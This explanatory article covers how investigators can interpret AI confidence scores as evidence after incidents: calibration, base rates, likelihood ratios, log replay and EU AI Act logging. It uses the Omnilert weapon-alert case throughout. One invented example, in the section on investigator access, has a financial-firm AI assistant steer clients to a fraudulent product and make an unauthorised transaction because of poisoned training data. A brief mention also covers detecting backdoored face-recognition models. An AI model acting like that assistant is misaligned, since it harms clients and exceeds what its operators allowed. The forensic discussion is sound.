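# Interpreting model confidence scores as evidence after an AI incident

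## What a recorded confidence score is and what investigators ask of it

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to one of its outputs, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Weapon detectors, face-recognition searches, robots and chatbots can produce these scores, and their operators often log them. After an AI system has contributed to harm, investigators may find a log entry such as "weapon, 0.95" or "93% match" and have to decide how much weight to give it as evidence. That depends on how the system computed the number and on what the investigators are trying to establish.

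In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a school has a camera and a weapon detector at its main entrance. One morning the detector logs "weapon, 0.95" for an arriving student. The score is above the alarm threshold of 0.80, so a guard stops the student, and a search finds a folding umbrella and no weapon. The 0.95 does not prove that the student was armed, but the detector was not necessarily faulty. If 95 of every 100 alerts with that score involve a weapon, this may have been one of the other five.

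In a real case close to the invented one, police drew their guns on a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025, after weapon-detection software from the company Omnilert raised an alert. The student had a bag of Doritos. Four teenagers sued on November 17, 2026, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents them. They allege that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent, as Matthews (2026) reported in *What is Omnilalert?* for Newsweek. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) describes the same complaint but writes "90% confidence." Calling the score a probability implies that outputs of this kind are right nine times in ten, which somebody would have to have measured, whereas "confidence" is just a label for whatever the software put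 out.

### From raw outputs to an alarm

The last layer of a neural network that sorts images into classes produces one raw number per class, a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. To turn them into something that looks like a set of probabilities, engineers commonly apply the softmax function, a step that *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) describes as a way to "mimic a probability function". For class *k* with logit *z*ₖ, the score is

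$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the school's detector has three classes and produces these invented logits for the student: 4.0 for weapon, 0.5 for umbrella and 0.0 for phone. The exponentials are 54.60, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 57.25. Dividing each by that total gives 0.95 for weapon, 0.03 for umbrella and 0.02 for phone.

The softmax makes the scores for the listed classes add up to exactly 1, even when the object belongs to none of them. If the object is a metal water bottle, "weapon" might get most of that total only because the other two classes fit even worse. The score also depends on how far apart the logits are, which engineers can change without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, a common method of adjusting scores, they divide every logit by the same constant before applying the softmax. With a constant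 of 2, the invented logits give "weapon" a score of 0.76, which is still the highest of the three but too low to trigger the alarm at 0.80.

Most object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image and label each box, score each class independently, so the scores need not add up to 1 (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026). They usually calculate each score with the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Applied to the same three logits, it gives 0.98 for weapon, 0.62 for umbrella and 0.50 for phone. This comparison only illustrates the arithmetic, because a network trained with a sigmoid would have learned different logits. Still, umbrella now looks like a serious alternative rather than a remote one, and an investigator who has only the top line of the log would see almost no difference.

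A threshold then turns the score into an alarm, and the same threshold can produce very different miss rates in different systems. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two publicly available detectors on 4,306 test images. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To keep misses to 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

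Sandireddy's study also shows that the score that triggers an alarm may not be the score of any single object. A detector can output several boxes for one image, so a rule has to combine their scores. One rule takes the highest score. Another, the noisy-OR, subtracts each of the three highest scores from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1, so several low scores can produce a high one. For invented box scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the highest-score rule gives 0.60 and the noisy-OR gives 0.88. At the invented school's threshold of 0.80, only the noisy-OR would have triggered the alarm.

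Setting a threshold means trading false alarms against misses. For a target miss rate of 5%, Sandireddy found false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke, depending on the detector and the rule. For a 1% target, the range rose to 6.7% to 21.9%. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* that the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common each class is. Whether a score crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on the operator's tolerance for false alarms and misses, so crossing it does not by itself make the score strong evidence.

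Some incidents leave no confidence score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that an object detector's misses have no confidence attached to them, and in the worst misses that Sandireddy examined, the detector had drawn no box even at a score of 0.001. The log may therefore hold nothing to interpret when a system is accused of failing to detect something, the opposite of the accusation in the Kenwood case. Matthews reports that a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has also sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

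### Four kinds of number under one name

The 0.95 in the invented log is a class probability, the number a classifier gives to one label. It is called a probability because of its form, but it may not behave as one. In logs, "confidence" also refers to at least three other things.

A face-recognition search produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two items are on the system's own scale. A "93% match" means that two faces are close on that scale, not that there is a 93% chance they belong to the same person. The same is true of scores from software that compares writing styles to identify the author of a disputed text. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, note that two of the most advanced systems output similarity scores that, without further processing, can only be used to compare one pair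 of texts with another.

Robots and other systems that choose actions may log policy confidence, which is either the probability the model assigned to the action it took or its estimate of how well that action would turn out. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of robots that follow written instructions, checks such scores against success at the task. But a robot can succeed at picking up a cup and still move in a way that is unsafe for a person standing nearby.

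A language model can also state its confidence, in words or figures, in the text it generates. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, tested on six sets of questions, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. A log field named "confidence" can hold any of these four kinds of number, so an investigator needs the system's documentation or code to identify which one it is before drawing conclusions from it.

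### Calibration, base rate and odds

Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes over a set of cases. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where Ŷ is the model's label, Y is the true label and P̂ is the score. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, in other words, 80 should be right. To check the invented detector, its vendor would need a calibration set, a collection of images for which people have already established the right answer. If 400 of those images scored about 0.95 and 380 of them showed a weapon, the detector is calibrated at that score. If only 300 did, a logged 0.95 corresponds to a frequency of 0.75.

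A single score cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, because the student at the door either had a weapon or did not. An expert who calls the 0.95 "calibrated" is making a claim about other images, and investigators can ask which ones. The answer matters because detectors often lose their calibration in new surroundings, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns in discussing distribution shift.

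Raw scores can also be too low, so an investigator cannot assume they always overstate accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers gave scores that were too low on familiar kinds of images. A more accurate model did not necessarily have scores that matched its accuracy more closely. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a newer model named ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 0.094 between score and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, with a gap of only 0.038.

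The base rate is how common an event is in a given population before anyone looks at a score. If one in 10,000 entries to the invented school involves a weapon, the base rate there is 0.0001. Test sets usually have very different base rates. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with a precision of 94.3%, meaning that 94.3% of its detections were correct. Of the 2,191 test images, 444 were free of weapons, so about 80% contained one. At a school door, almost every image is free of weapons and any detection in it would be a false alarm, so precision would be much lower even if the detector made errors at the same rates.

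The Baltimore County figures fit this pattern. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. As Matthews notes, this does not mean the error rate was 99%, because some alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Odds express a probability *p* as the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, and the invented base rate is odds of 1 to 9,999. Forensic scientists like odds because they can update them for new evidence by multiplying. The prior odds times the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other) give the posterior odds. Reading the logged 0.95 as "19 to 1 that the student was armed" treats it as posterior odds, as if the software had already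 allowed for how rare weapons are at that door. The score is not a likelihood ratio either, and Negroni and colleagues point out that converting a score between 0 and 1 to log odds does not make it one.

### Four questions for one score

An investigator may put four different questions to the same logged number:

1. What was true in the world?
2. What did the system register?
3. Did the score cause the outcome?
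4. What could people reasonably have concluded from it?

At the invented school, the guard's search found an umbrella, which answers the question about the world, so the 0.95 score adds nothing on that point. The score would matter far more if the student had walked away and nobody had recovered the object, because it might then be among the few pieces of evidence about what the student was carrying.

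Investigators can learn little from a score about what the system reacted to, as the Kenwood case shows. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag itself. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported that finding and also reported that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. A score of 90% is compatible with both accounts, so investigators would need the image and the model to choose between them.

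Causation depends on what each person and machine did with the number. In the invented case, a score of 0.81 would have set off the same alarm as 0.95. How far the score exceeded the threshold made no difference to what followed if the guard saw only a flashing light, but it may have made a great deal of difference if the screen displayed "95%". The chain of events at Kenwood was longer. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 school safety staff and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7:23. The alert started these events, but the armed response also required a human error after other people had already corrected the software's mistake.

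What people could reasonably have concluded depends on what they saw and knew at the time. The Kenwood principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message, according to The Banner. An administrator who knew that fewer than one in a hundred alerts had needed the police had good reason to check before calling them, whatever the score. It is less certain whether the county's administrators had learned how to handle alerts. Investigators heard that all of them had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance logs.

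## Checking that the logged score is the one the system acted on

If a log reads "weapon, 0.95", the model may not have produced that score, and a different score may have set off the alarm. Software between the model and the log can average, combine, round or discard scores, and people can edit the entry afterwards. The figures for the school detector below are again invented.

### From the model's output to the log entry

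A detector may score many video frames a second, and the scores for one object can vary from frame to frame. Engineers may therefore average the scores over several frames, so that one odd frame does not cause an alarm. If the school's detector averages five frames, a logged 0.95 could come from five frames that each scored 0.95, or from four at 0.99 and one at 0.79. The system may also log a different number from the one that triggered the alarm. Suppose the alarm went off when the average reached 0.81, as the student came through the door. The software kept tracking the student and, once the student had left the picture, logged the highest average, 0.95, although the guard had responded to an alarm triggered at 0.81.

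A system with more than one sensor may log only a combined score. Suppose the entrance also has a metal sensor, which gives 0.89, while the camera gives only 0.70. One way to combine the scores is to convert them to odds and multiply. The camera's 2.33 to 1 times the metal sensor's 8.09 to 1 gives 18.9 to 1, or a score of 0.95. The camera's score alone would not have reached the threshold of 0.80. This method assumes that weapons and harmless objects are equally common beforehand and that the two sensors make their mistakes independently. A folding umbrella with a steel frame could easily produce a falsely high score from both.

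Rounding distorts the odds most near the ends of the scale. A log with two decimal places stores 0.9996, or odds of about 2,500 to 1, as 1.00. An investigator who has only the logged value knows just that the score was at least 0.995, or odds of at least 199 to 1. Rounding can also mislead near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a score of 0.796 is logged as 0.80 and looks like an alarm that failed to go off.

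Some logs leave out most of what the system did. If the school logs only scores above 0.80, an empty log for 7:58 a.m. could mean the detector gave everything a low score, drew no boxes or had been switched off. Other systems log only changes. An entry of "weapon, 0.95" at 8:02:11, followed by "no object" at 8:02:19, suggests the score stayed near 0.95 for eight seconds, but a frozen camera would leave the same gap. Investigators can tell the two apart if the system also logs a regular signal that it is still running.

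People may change a log entry later, for instance by marking an alert as false or correcting its label, and some databases overwrite the earlier version. If a database had kept only the latest status of the Kenwood alert, a copy made the next morning would have shown "cancelled", not what people had seen at 7:04 the evening before. Investigators therefore need the edit history as well as the entry.

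### What investigators need to preserve

To interpret the 0.95 score months later, an investigator needs the image as the model received it, because the compressed copy on the guard's screen may lack detail and get a different score. The investigator also needs the preprocessing code, which crops and resizes the image before it reaches the model, and any calibration layer, which adjusts the model's scores using a method such as temperature scaling.

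The exact version of the model matters too, and a product name doesn't identify it. Engineers can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file changes. The hash is useful after an incident only if somebody recorded one beforehand to compare it with. In *AI Forensics*, a master's thesis on face recognition at the Politecnico di Torino, Scamardo used such hashes, together with other checks, to detect models that had acquired a hidden backdoor during training.

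The threshold can change even when the model doesn't, so the investigator needs the setting in force at the time. The investigator also needs to check the time stamps against one another, because the camera, the server and the guard's phone may use separate clocks. The Kenwood alert and its cancellation were only about two minutes apart, so a clock three minutes off could have put them in the wrong order.

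### Why a replay can give a different score

In a replay, investigators run the preserved model on the preserved input and compare the result with the log. If the school's detector gives 0.95 again for the same image, the logged figure is probably the model's output for that frame. If it gives 0.70, investigators have to look for smoothing, a second sensor, a different image or a changed model. A matching result does not show that the score was accurate, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

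Replay is harder when another company runs the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the provider may update or retire the model without notice. The investigator would then be testing a different system. Many language-model systems also search a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and add what they find to the model's input. If somebody has edited those documents since the incident, the same question leads to a different input.

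Sampling is another source of variation. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can make the random choices repeatable by fixing a seed, the number from which the software generates them. They can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Neither setting guarantees the same result, because the probabilities can vary slightly from run to run.

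This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format common for language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078 when 1.0 is added. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a sum that rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0 again.

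On a busy server, the order of the additions can depend on other customers' requests. The server processes requests in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip's software splits up the additions differently depending on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an argument by researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that this is often why users get different results. The calculation may be exactly repeatable for a given batch size, but the user does not control that size. An investigator who has preserved the whole request may therefore still be unable to recreate the conditions in which the server answered it.

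Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four language models on four types of chip and asked each question in a batch with 1 to 15 others. They repeated each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

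Those figures make the effect look smaller than it is for a borderline score. Roughly 90% of the probabilities were below 0.1 to begin with, and Fu and colleagues found that variation was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The raw logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. With two classes, a small change δ in the gap between the logits moves the probability *p* by about

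$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

If δ were 0.1, for example, a probability of 0.50 would move by 0.025 and one of 0.95 by 0.005. Numerical noise of that size could push a score of 0.80 across the school's threshold, but it could not explain a drop from 0.95 to 0.70. The experiments covered language models on single chips, though, and Fu and colleagues expect that spreading a model over several chips could add more variation.

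Small differences can grow when a model generates a long text. Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. When one model ran in BF16, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. In the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. In one example, the most likely next word under one configuration was "know", at 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". Under another, it was "have", at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know", and the two answers diverged from there. If the logged score is a confidence that a language model generated as part of its text, a replay may therefore produce a different answer and a different confidence.

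Providers can prevent rounding from changing a score when the rest of the batch changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that do this with specially written chip routines, which make outputs identical to the last bit. This only helps if the provider was using those routines at the time of the incident. Replaying the input on such a server afterwards would give the same score every time, though not necessarily the logged one. On an ordinary server, investigators can replay the input many times and report the range of scores. If the logged score lies far outside that range, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and a change in the model, the input or the settings becomes more likely.

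### What investigators can reach

Few investigators can obtain everything that a replay requires. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the investigator has | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights, its training data and settings, and the logs | Well-supported findings about causes, which others can reproduce |
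| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, the retrieval store, records of the system's actions and its settings, but no weights or training data | A partial reconstruction and a probable cause |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | A description of the system's behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

An invented case illustrates the levels of access. An AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The company that supplied the model has white-box access and concludes with high confidence that poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that a suspicious document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. It reports with medium confidence. A regulator with black-box access can show that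 the behaviour was systematic but not whether it came from the model or from its inputs. The regulator also learns that the supplier has already updated the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these levels as idealised and warn that even white-box methods indicate a cause without automatically proving it. More access to the model does not always help establish which score a system acted on. A vendor with the school detector's weights but no saved image could not replay the incident. The school could use its complete logs to show that the alarm went off at 0.81, even without the weights.

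Some evidence disappears much faster than the rest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility, adapted from a 2002 guideline for conventional digital evidence, which tells investigators what to collect first:

1. the memory of the chips that run the model
2. the full text or other context given to the model
3. network traffic and calls to other software while in transit
4. the memory of the host computer
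5. the logs
6. the retrieval store
7. saved records of an AI agent's actions, and its memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the history of how the developer produced the model

The school detector's logits and unsmoothed frame scores would be in the first and fourth of these places, where the next images might overwrite them within a second. Nobody can recover them afterwards unless the system was already saving them. The weights and training data last much longer but usually stay with the developer. So the people an incident affects first often have the least access to the evidence that could best explain it.

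The main gap that Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify is the lack of model-version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. Without this record, an investigator with only black-box access has to take the provider's word for which version was running. Investigators also have no standard procedure for obtaining evidence from providers, and no settled way to express uncertainty when they have to study a substitute model because they cannot get the original. Nobody has yet evaluated the proposed framework across a body of real investigations.

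### Logging and reporting duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to keep part of this evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months. Article 12 does not mention confidence scores. Its most detailed list, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but not the similarity score.

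A vendor could therefore argue that a log with the time of each alarm but no score complies. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun read Article 12 as calling for enough traceability to reconstruct how the system functioned, which is hard to do without the score that set off the alarm. Technical standards may settle the point. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging and its European counterpart had both advanced but neither was final. According to an October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the only harmonised standard published so far under the Act concerns quality management.

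The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Annex III does not list weapon detection, so a detector like the invented school's may not count as high-risk.

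Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Until they report an incident, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which should help preserve the model for a replay. Organisations that use such a system must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately". The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets this as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

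The July amendment did not postpone Article 73, which has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, and the amendment leaves unclear whether providers have to report incidents before then. It does give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a more direct way to protect evidence by letting it order operators of systems it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. Those systems include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Such an order could cover confidence scores that the operator has recorded and not yet deleted.

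## Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

To use a score of 0.95 as evidence, an investigator needs to know how often armed people get that score and how often unarmed people do. At the school entrance, let H₁ be the hypothesis that the student was carrying a weapon and H₂ the hypothesis that the student was not. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the score *s* is under each of them:

$$LR = \frac{p(s \mid H_1)}{p(s \mid H_2)}$$

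The vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis. All the school's figures are still invented.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once the evidence is in:

$$P(H_1 \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{p(s)}$$

The same equation holds for H₂. Dividing one by the other cancels *p*(*s*), the overall probability of the score, and leaves

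$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid s)}{P(H_2 \mid s)} = \frac{p(s \mid H_1)}{p(s \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The posterior odds are on the left, and the likelihood ratio and prior odds are on the right. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) recommends that in court the expert supply the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supply the prior odds, which depend on the rest of the case.

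Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-likelihood ratio is 0 when the evidence is neutral, positive when it supports H₁, and negative when it supports H₂. Many of the methods below use this form.

### Dividing out the calibration set's prior odds

A calibrated score is already a posterior probability, but for the calibration set and not for the school door. It reflects both what the image looks like and how common weapons were among the labelled images. To get the likelihood ratio, an investigator has to convert the score to odds and divide by the prior odds in the calibration set. If π is the share of armed people in that set, then

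$$LR = \frac{s/(1-s)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) used this conversion in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* to estimate what a phone's owner had been doing. Their software gave each minute of data a calibrated score for one activity against another, such as driving against running. They turned the score into odds and divided those odds by the ratio of the two activities in the training data.

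The table shows the same calculation for two possible calibration sets of 10,000 images each. In each set, 380 of the 400 images that score 0.95 show a weapon, so the detector is calibrated at that score.

| | Half the set armed | A tenth of the set armed |
|---|---|---|
| Armed images | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Unarmed images | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Armed images scoring 0.95 | 380 (7.6%) | 380 (38%) |
| Unarmed images scoring 0.95 | 20 (0.4%) | 20 (0.22%) |
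| Likelihood ratio | 19 | 171 |
| Probability of a weapon at the school door | 0.19% | 1.7% |

The last row uses the school's base rate of 1 in 10,000, or prior odds of 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 19 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 526, and multiplying by 171 gives about 1 to 58.

The ratio is higher for the second set because weapons were rarer in it, so an image needed much stronger signs of a weapon to reach 0.95. An image with a likelihood ratio of 19 scores 0.95 if half the calibration images contained a weapon, but only 0.68 if a tenth did, which is too low to set off the alarm. The ratio for a given score is lower when weapons are common. About 80% of the test images for the surveillance system described earlier contained a weapon, and on a set like that, a calibrated 0.95 would have a likelihood ratio of only about 5.

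An investigator therefore has to ask the vendor for the make-up of the calibration set. Counting the images may not be enough, because engineers often give the rarer class extra weight. McCarthy and colleagues, for example, weighted activities by inverse frequency. If a vendor does this when fitting the calibration, the two classes count equally, so the prior odds to divide out are 1 to 1, however many images each class has.

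Developers can avoid the problem by designing the system to output a likelihood ratio. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes how to train a calibrator to do this, with the prior as a separate, fixed setting. The system's log would then contain a likelihood ratio that any user could combine with their own prior odds.

The guard could still have been right to stop the student at a posterior probability of 0.19%. Under the decision rule that Negroni and colleagues set out, acting is worthwhile when the posterior odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At odds of 1 to 526, stopping people with this score is worthwhile if missing a weapon is more than 526 times as bad as stopping an unarmed student. A brief bag check might meet that condition when an armed police response would not.

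### The transposed conditional

The probability of a score of 0.95 if the student was unarmed, *p*(*s* | H₂), is 0.4%. The probability that the student was unarmed given that score, *P*(H₂ | *s*), is 99.8% at this school. A lawyer would be confusing the two if they argued that, because only 0.4% of unarmed people get a score of 0.95, there is only a 0.4% chance that the student was unarmed. Statisticians call this mistake the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

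Counting entries makes the mistake easier to see. Of ten million entries to the school, 1,000 would involve a weapon, and 76 of those would score 0.95. Of the 9,999,000 entries without a weapon, 39,996 would get the same score. An unarmed person is unlikely to score 0.95, but there are so many unarmed people that they account for nearly all the 0.95 scores.

Experts who report likelihood ratios can still commit the fallacy. Cuellar points out that they do so by reading the ratio as the posterior odds, which assumes prior odds of 1 to 1. If half the people in the calibration set were armed, anyone who takes the logged 0.95 at face value makes the same mistake, implicitly assuming that half the people at the door carry weapons.

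Cuellar works through an example adapted from a real murder case. The victim's jacket was missing a zipper pull, and police found one of the same kind in the defendant's backyard. A clothing company had ordered 5 million such zippers for the state. Cuellar guessed that there were 100 times as many zippers of other kinds, so about 1% of all other pulls would be consistent with the jacket, and the likelihood ratio is 101. But only one of the roughly 505 million pulls came from the jacket, so the prior odds are about 1 to 505 million and the posterior odds are about 1 to 5 million.

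Cuellar warns that the results may be sensitive to the guess. The likelihood ratio certainly is, since it would fall to 11 if there were only ten times as many other zippers. But the prior odds would then be 1 to 55 million, so the posterior odds would still be 1 to 5 million. A likelihood ratio and its prior odds therefore have to refer to the same population. At the school, an investigator could not combine a ratio measured on everyone who comes through the door with the share of weapons among people whom guards already suspected.

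### An alarm and an exact score are different evidence

If the guard saw only a flashing light, their evidence was that the score was at least 0.80. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If the detector raises an alarm for 90% of armed people and 1% of unarmed people, the ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90. An investigator who reads 0.95 in the log has more specific evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 19 if half the people in the calibration set were armed.

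Both figures can be right. Here is one way in which the scores in that calibration set could produce them:

| Score | Armed images (of 5,000) | Unarmed images (of 5,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 120 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 380 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.96 to 1.00 | 4,000 | 10 | 400 |
| Any alarm | 4,500 | 50 | 90 |

Most armed people score above 0.95, which raises the likelihood ratio for alarms as a whole. Someone who knows only that the alarm went off must allow for a score of 0.99. The logged score rules that out, so here it is weaker evidence than the alarm alone. The exact score would be stronger evidence if a tenth of the calibration set was armed. A score of 0.95 would then have a ratio of 171, compared with 90 for an alarm with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

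Medical researchers have long confused the two quantities, according to *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*. *Autoantibodies in Rheumatoid Arthritis* cites an analysis of 37 studies in which a positive result on a common antibody test had a likelihood ratio of 12.46. A separate study divided the results of one version of the test into three ranges, and the ratio was 27.7 for the highest range and roughly 5 for the middle one. A doctor who is told only that a result is positive could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how strongly it supports the diagnosis.

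An investigator should use the ratio of 90 to assess what the guard could have concluded from the light, and the ratio of 19 to assess whether the student was armed. Multiplying the two would be a mistake, because a score of 0.95 already implies that the alarm went off.

### Mapping raw scores to likelihood ratios

Dividing out the prior odds works only for calibrated scores. For raw scores and similarity scores, an analyst can instead estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled cases. There are three common ways to do this.

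**Logistic regression** assumes that the log-likelihood ratio is a straight-line function of the raw score:

$$\log LR = a\,s + b$$

The analyst fits the curve that best predicts the labels from the scores, then subtracts the log of the labelled set's prior odds. The analyst estimates only two numbers, *a* and *b*, from the data, so the method can work with fairly small sets.

An obvious objection is that logistic regression never calculates the two likelihoods in the ratio. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) answers it by comparing the method with one that does. If the scores of armed and unarmed people both follow bell curves with the same spread, the log of the ratio between the curves is itself a straight line. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviation σ, its slope and intercept are

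$$a = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad b = -\frac{a(\mu_1+\mu_2)}{2}$$

Suppose raw scores average 3 for armed people and −1 for unarmed people, with a standard deviation of 2. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, so a raw score of 4 has a log-likelihood ratio of 3, or a likelihood ratio of about 20. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* found logistic regression appropriate for estimating likelihood ratios in simulations where the true ratios were known. The scores in those simulations reflected both how similar the items were and how unusual they were. Many similarity scores don't account for how unusual the items are.

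A straight line gives a likelihood ratio for any score, even where there are no data. In the same example, a raw score of 10 gives a ratio of about 8,100, although the calibration set may contain no unarmed person with a score near 10. McCarthy and colleagues therefore capped their likelihood ratios at limits that depended on how much data they had.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence. The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV). For example, four groups of 100 images, in order of rising score, might contain 20, 50, 40 and 90 images of armed people. The third group has fewer than the second, so the algorithm merges them and gives both a rate of 45%. Half of the 400 images show armed people, so the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratios are 0.25, 0.82, 0.82 and 9. The method can follow almost any rising curve,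 but it is unreliable at the ends. If the top group had contained no images of unarmed people, its ratio would have been infinite.

**Density estimation** models the scores of each group separately and divides one curve by the other. In kernel density estimation, the analyst puts a small bump at every observed score and adds the bumps to make a smooth curve. Negroni and colleagues tried this on scores from their detectors of synthetic speech and noted that the likelihood ratio is not guaranteed to rise with the score. A few stray cases can create a dip, making a score of 0.96 weaker evidence than 0.95. They also tried fitting two bell curves of equal width, which prevents such dips but can fit badly if the real scores have a different shape.

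Logistic regression can also combine several scores, such as those from the school's camera and metal sensor, without assuming that their mistakes are independent. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, a regression fitted to both scores can give those scores less weight. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, used this method to combine seven systems that compare writing styles, and found that combining them made the systems better at telling authors apart.

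None of these methods can make up for an unsuitable set of labelled cases. For example, scores from bright, posed photographs may be of little use for interpreting the score of an image taken at a dim entrance on a wet morning. A later section covers what happens when conditions change.

### Checking the ratios

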